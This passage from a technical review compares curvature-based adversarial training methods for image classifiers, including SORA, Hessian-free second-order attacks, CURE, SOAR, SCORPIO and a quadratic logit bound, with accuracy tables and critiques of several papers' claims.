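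Unlike the derivation, the algorithm draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*, with α* capped at 2ε. It also replaces the numerator α with a constant, 0.02. Teymourian and colleagues say a small constant keeps the derivation valid. However, the constant also weakens the response to curvature. On a quadratic loss with its peak at distance a, α* settles near √(0.04a) unless it reaches the cap, so reducing a to a quarter only halves α*.

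For a ReLU network, the exact Hessian would be useless here because the cross-entropy loss never curves downwards within a linear region, so the rule would always choose the largest step. SORA can detect a peak in such a network only because its two gradients come from points far enough apart to have kinks between them.

Teymourian and colleagues also use the same two gradients as an early warning, by tracking the cosine of the angle between them, which they call PertAlign. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. PertAlign measures only changes in the gradient's direction. With two classes and linear logits, that direction stays the same however strongly the loss curves, but SORA's ratio v would still reflect the change in slope.

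### What the step-size rule achieved

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other one-step methods on PathMNIST, which contains medical images of tissue, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at a per-pixel limit of 8/255. AAER penalises attacked images whose loss has fallen. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the same network architecture.

| Training method | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
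|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

SORA had a huge lead on PathMNIST because the other three methods collapsed. On ImageNet-100, where N-FGSM and AAER kept some robustness, SORA beat AAER by only 1.4 points under AutoAttack, although it was nine points more accurate on unaltered images.

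The other methods used settings their developers had recommended for standard datasets. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. Two other one-step methods, ELLE and MultiGrad, stayed robust on the harder datasets but needed much more time or memory.

The best evidence for the curvature rule is that removing it lowered PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, though accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.69% to 89.93%. Removing the random step for each pixel value made almost no difference to PGD accuracy. A constant step tuned for PathMNIST would be a stricter comparison, because part of the benefit may come simply from using shorter steps.

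On CIFAR-10, the rule chose the largest step in all but a few early batches. With that step, SORA was just FGSM with random step sizes, so curvature had almost no effect on its results there. The rule seems to help mainly where one-step training would otherwise collapse.

### Training on attacks from a Krylov solver

Qian and colleagues used the more computationally demanding approach of training networks on second-order attacks. Their attack steps along H⁻¹g, although the quadratic model's stationary point is at −H⁻¹g. The eigenvalues of H determine whether that point is a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point.

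| Eigenvalues of the loss Hessian | Point where the derivative is zero | Effect of a step along +H⁻¹g on the model |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | minimum of the loss | raises it |
| All negative | maximum of the loss | lowers it |
| Both signs, none zero | saddle | raises or lowers it |
| Some zero, the rest positive | a flat set of minima, or no such point | H has no inverse |

A step of αH⁻¹g changes the quadratic model's value by (α + ½α²)gᵀH⁻¹g, which gives the last column. An attacker wants the stationary point only when all the eigenvalues of H are negative, and in that case the changed sign moves the attack directly away from it.

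Rounding can also distort the gradient differences that the solver uses. Qian and colleagues recommend a step of at most 10⁻⁵ for these differences. On CIFAR-10, moving that far along a unit vector changes a typical pixel by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. This is only about three times the gap between neighbouring numbers from 0.5 to 1 in single precision, the usual format for neural networks.

At the recommended tolerances, the solver built a subspace of 65 to 117 dimensions on CIFAR-10. For a ten-class ReLU network, the exact Hessian would give at most nine dimensions, so the rest must come from rounding errors or kinks in the ReLUs.

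A later version, *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), justifies its choice of solver by calling the Hessian non-symmetric, but the Hessian of a twice-differentiable loss is always symmetric. It also reports that its attack took an hour longer than AutoAttack on all of CIFAR-10, using one graphics card.

Qian and colleagues say that fewer than four iterations match 7 or 20 iterations of PGD. But four iterations at the recommended tolerances would take roughly 260 to 470 gradients. Each training update would then need 33 to 59 times as much computation as in the seven-step PGD training they compare against.

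They report the following percentage accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. SOAR and SCORPIO are defences based on the quadratic model.

| Training method | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Second-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.64 | 42.86 | 40.59 | 38.19 |
| TRADES | 85.61 | 45.38 | 41.34 | 40.26 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 19.66 | 35.45 |
| SCORPIO | 86.58 | 49.56 | 39.27 | 38.75 |
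| Second-order attacks | 85.47 | 54.72 | 45.98 | 49.27 |

Their attack beats AutoAttack by 0.5 to 2.4 points on three of these networks but is far weaker than AutoAttack on the SOAR network. Training on their attack gives the best accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.6 points above TRADES. AutoAttack is stronger than their attack on the network trained this way, which suggests that the network has partly adapted to the attack it was trained on.

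Several baseline figures in these comparisons match those in *SOAR* to the last digit, including the 80.64% and 42.86% for PGD training. Those results came from a smaller ResNet-10, so some of the apparent gain may come from using a larger network. The mismatch is worse in the MNIST table, where the SOAR row for ResNet-18 repeats four results that *SOAR* gives for CIFAR-10. The 2024 version has the same tables. The MNIST results can't be relied on, and the CIFAR-10 gain needs an independent test.

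Qian and colleagues also claim to prove that their attack is superior to PGD. They rely on a bound from Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, which limits the difference in loss between the best attack and the quadratic one to

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3

where M bounds the third derivatives. The same bound holds for any two changes within the limit, even if one of them is random, so it can't show that one attack is better than another.

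### Penalising curvature directly

A developer can also add a curvature penalty to the training loss. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarial training shrinks the eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Its method, CURE, tries to get the same benefit by shrinking the curvature directly. It chooses a direction z from the sign of the gradient and penalises ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖², which is approximately h²‖Hz‖².

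CURE's penalty is squared, so it penalises downward curvature as much as upward curvature. Only upward curvature raises the quadratic model's value, but reducing downward curvature can still help training because it makes one-step attacks less likely to overshoot.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts later tested CURE on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. At a per-pixel limit of 8/255, it kept 23.0% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for PGD training. At a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the figures were 54.6% and 68.8%. They tuned CURE themselves, and *SOAR* reports a failed attempt to reproduce CURE's published results, so these figures may understate how robust CURE can be.

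### SOAR's bound on the worst loss

CURE leaves the gradient out of its penalty, whereas SOAR penalises an estimate of the largest value the whole quadratic model can reach. It combines g and H in one larger matrix B, with H in the top left, g along the edges and 1 in the corner. With u = (δ, 1), the model becomes

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ = ½uᵀBu − ½

SOAR replaces the box with the ball around it, so ‖u‖² is at most dε² + 1 and the model's value is at most ½(dε² + 1)‖B‖ − ½, where ‖B‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of B. SOAR then replaces ‖B‖ with the average length of Bz for Gaussian vectors z, and estimates that average from gradient differences.

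That last replacement can break the bound. For one pixel with g = H = 1 and ε = 1, the model reaches 1.5, but SOAR's formula gives only 1.10. The root-mean-square length of Bz would give a valid bound, which here is exactly 1.5. On real images, the slack from replacing the box with a ball may hide the error.

SOAR's penalty also does not depend on the sign of the curvature. If g = 0 and the loss curves only downwards, no perturbation increases the value of the quadratic model, yet the penalty is the same as if the loss curved upwards by the same amount.

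Another weakness of the penalty is that g and H both shrink as the network becomes confident in the right answer. In early experiments, networks reached nearly 100% confidence, which made the penalty ineffective without making them robust. The researchers therefore move each image by a random start and one PGD step within half the limit before computing the penalty there.

The table compares SOAR with PGD training and with FOAR, a version of SOAR that uses only the gradient. All three use ResNet-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, and the figures are percentage accuracies. The targeted attack is the part of AutoAttack that uses differences between logits.

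| Training method | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | Targeted logit attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.64 | 42.86 | 38.99 | 47.84 |
| FOAR | 65.84 | 32.28 | 27.56 | 35.92 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 18.25 | 35.94 |

Under ordinary PGD, SOAR was 13 points more accurate than PGD training, but under the logit attack it had less than half the accuracy of PGD training. Adding the Hessian to FOAR raised accuracy under PGD by 24 points but lowered it under the logit attack by nine. At a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, SOAR beat FOAR under the logit attack, 52.64% to 46.91%, but PGD training was still ahead at 60.11%.

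More PGD steps and restarts hadn't exposed the weakness, and neither had SimBA, a black-box attack that left SOAR with 68.57% accuracy. The researchers suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, hidden useful gradients or relied on too loose an approximation. They argue that SOAR isn't a complete failure, because gradient-free attacks didn't reduce its accuracy to zero. Still, ordinary PGD training would have been a better choice at 8/255.

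### SCORPIO and the vanishing Hessian

SCORPIO, the method of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, uses the quadratic model only to find an attack v. It then adds r[L(x + v) − L(x)] to the ordinary loss L(x), using the network's actual loss at both points. With r = 1, the total is L(x + v), so the method is adversarial training with a different attack. On CIFAR-10, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts chose values of r between 0.999 and 1.15.

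To find v, SCORPIO takes Frank–Wolfe steps that move 1, 2/3 and 1/2 of the way to each new target. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that these steps never lower the quadratic model if H is PSD. Downward curvature can make these steps fail. For one pixel with g = 1, H = −4 and ε = 1, starting from v = 1, three steps end at v = −1/3. The model's value there is −0.56, which is worse than the value of 0 with no perturbation.

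The way SCORPIO estimates curvature matters even more. In its forward-difference version, the gradient of the quadratic model at v is

g + Hv ≈ g(x) + [g(x + hv) − g(x)]/h

If h = 1, the two copies of g(x) cancel and leave g(x + v), the ordinary gradient at the attacked image. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts chose h between 0.95 and 1.15 for this version on CIFAR-10, so SCORPIO is close to a first-order attack that takes a few well-chosen steps.

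The quadratic model works well for adversarial training. Each three-step attack takes four gradients to build, compared with ten for PGD training, and the trained network kept 50.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.5% for PGD training. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5 in both training and testing, a network trained on one-step quadratic attacks kept 65.97% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 62.81% for one trained on three-step PGD.

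When used to attack networks after training, the quadratic method was slightly stronger than ten-step PGD against robust networks but much weaker against undefended ones. This fits the theory, because robust training usually makes the loss smoother and the quadratic model more accurate.

SCORPIO also held up better than SOAR in later tests. Qian and colleagues report that its accuracy fell to 39.27% under AutoAttack, close to the 40.59% for PGD training. Their table has the problems described above, but SCORPIO's reported accuracy did not collapse as SOAR's did.

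### A quadratic bound on the logits

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, avoid the input Hessian altogether. They use a quadratic in the logits, where cross-entropy is convex and its curvature is at most ½ in any direction. If an attack changes the logits by Δ = z(x + δ) − z(x), then

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (p − e_y)ᵀΔ + ¼‖Δ‖²

The method finds δ with an existing one-step attack and trains on the right-hand side. It computes Δ by running the network on both images, so Δ includes the effects of kinks and of curvature of either sign, and has no Taylor error.

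The bound can be very pessimistic, though. In the earlier two-class example, the loss rises by 5, but the new bound allows a rise of 12.6 if the attack lowers one logit by 5 and raises the other by 5. You and Lee warn that such pessimism can reduce accuracy on unaltered images late in training, so one version of their method gradually replaces the bound with the ordinary adversarial loss.

They report that adding the bound to existing fast methods improves robustness significantly, and they think a smoother loss is the likely reason. But the bound applies only to the δ that the one-step attack found. If that attack overshoots a peak, the loss between the original input and δ can still exceed the bound.
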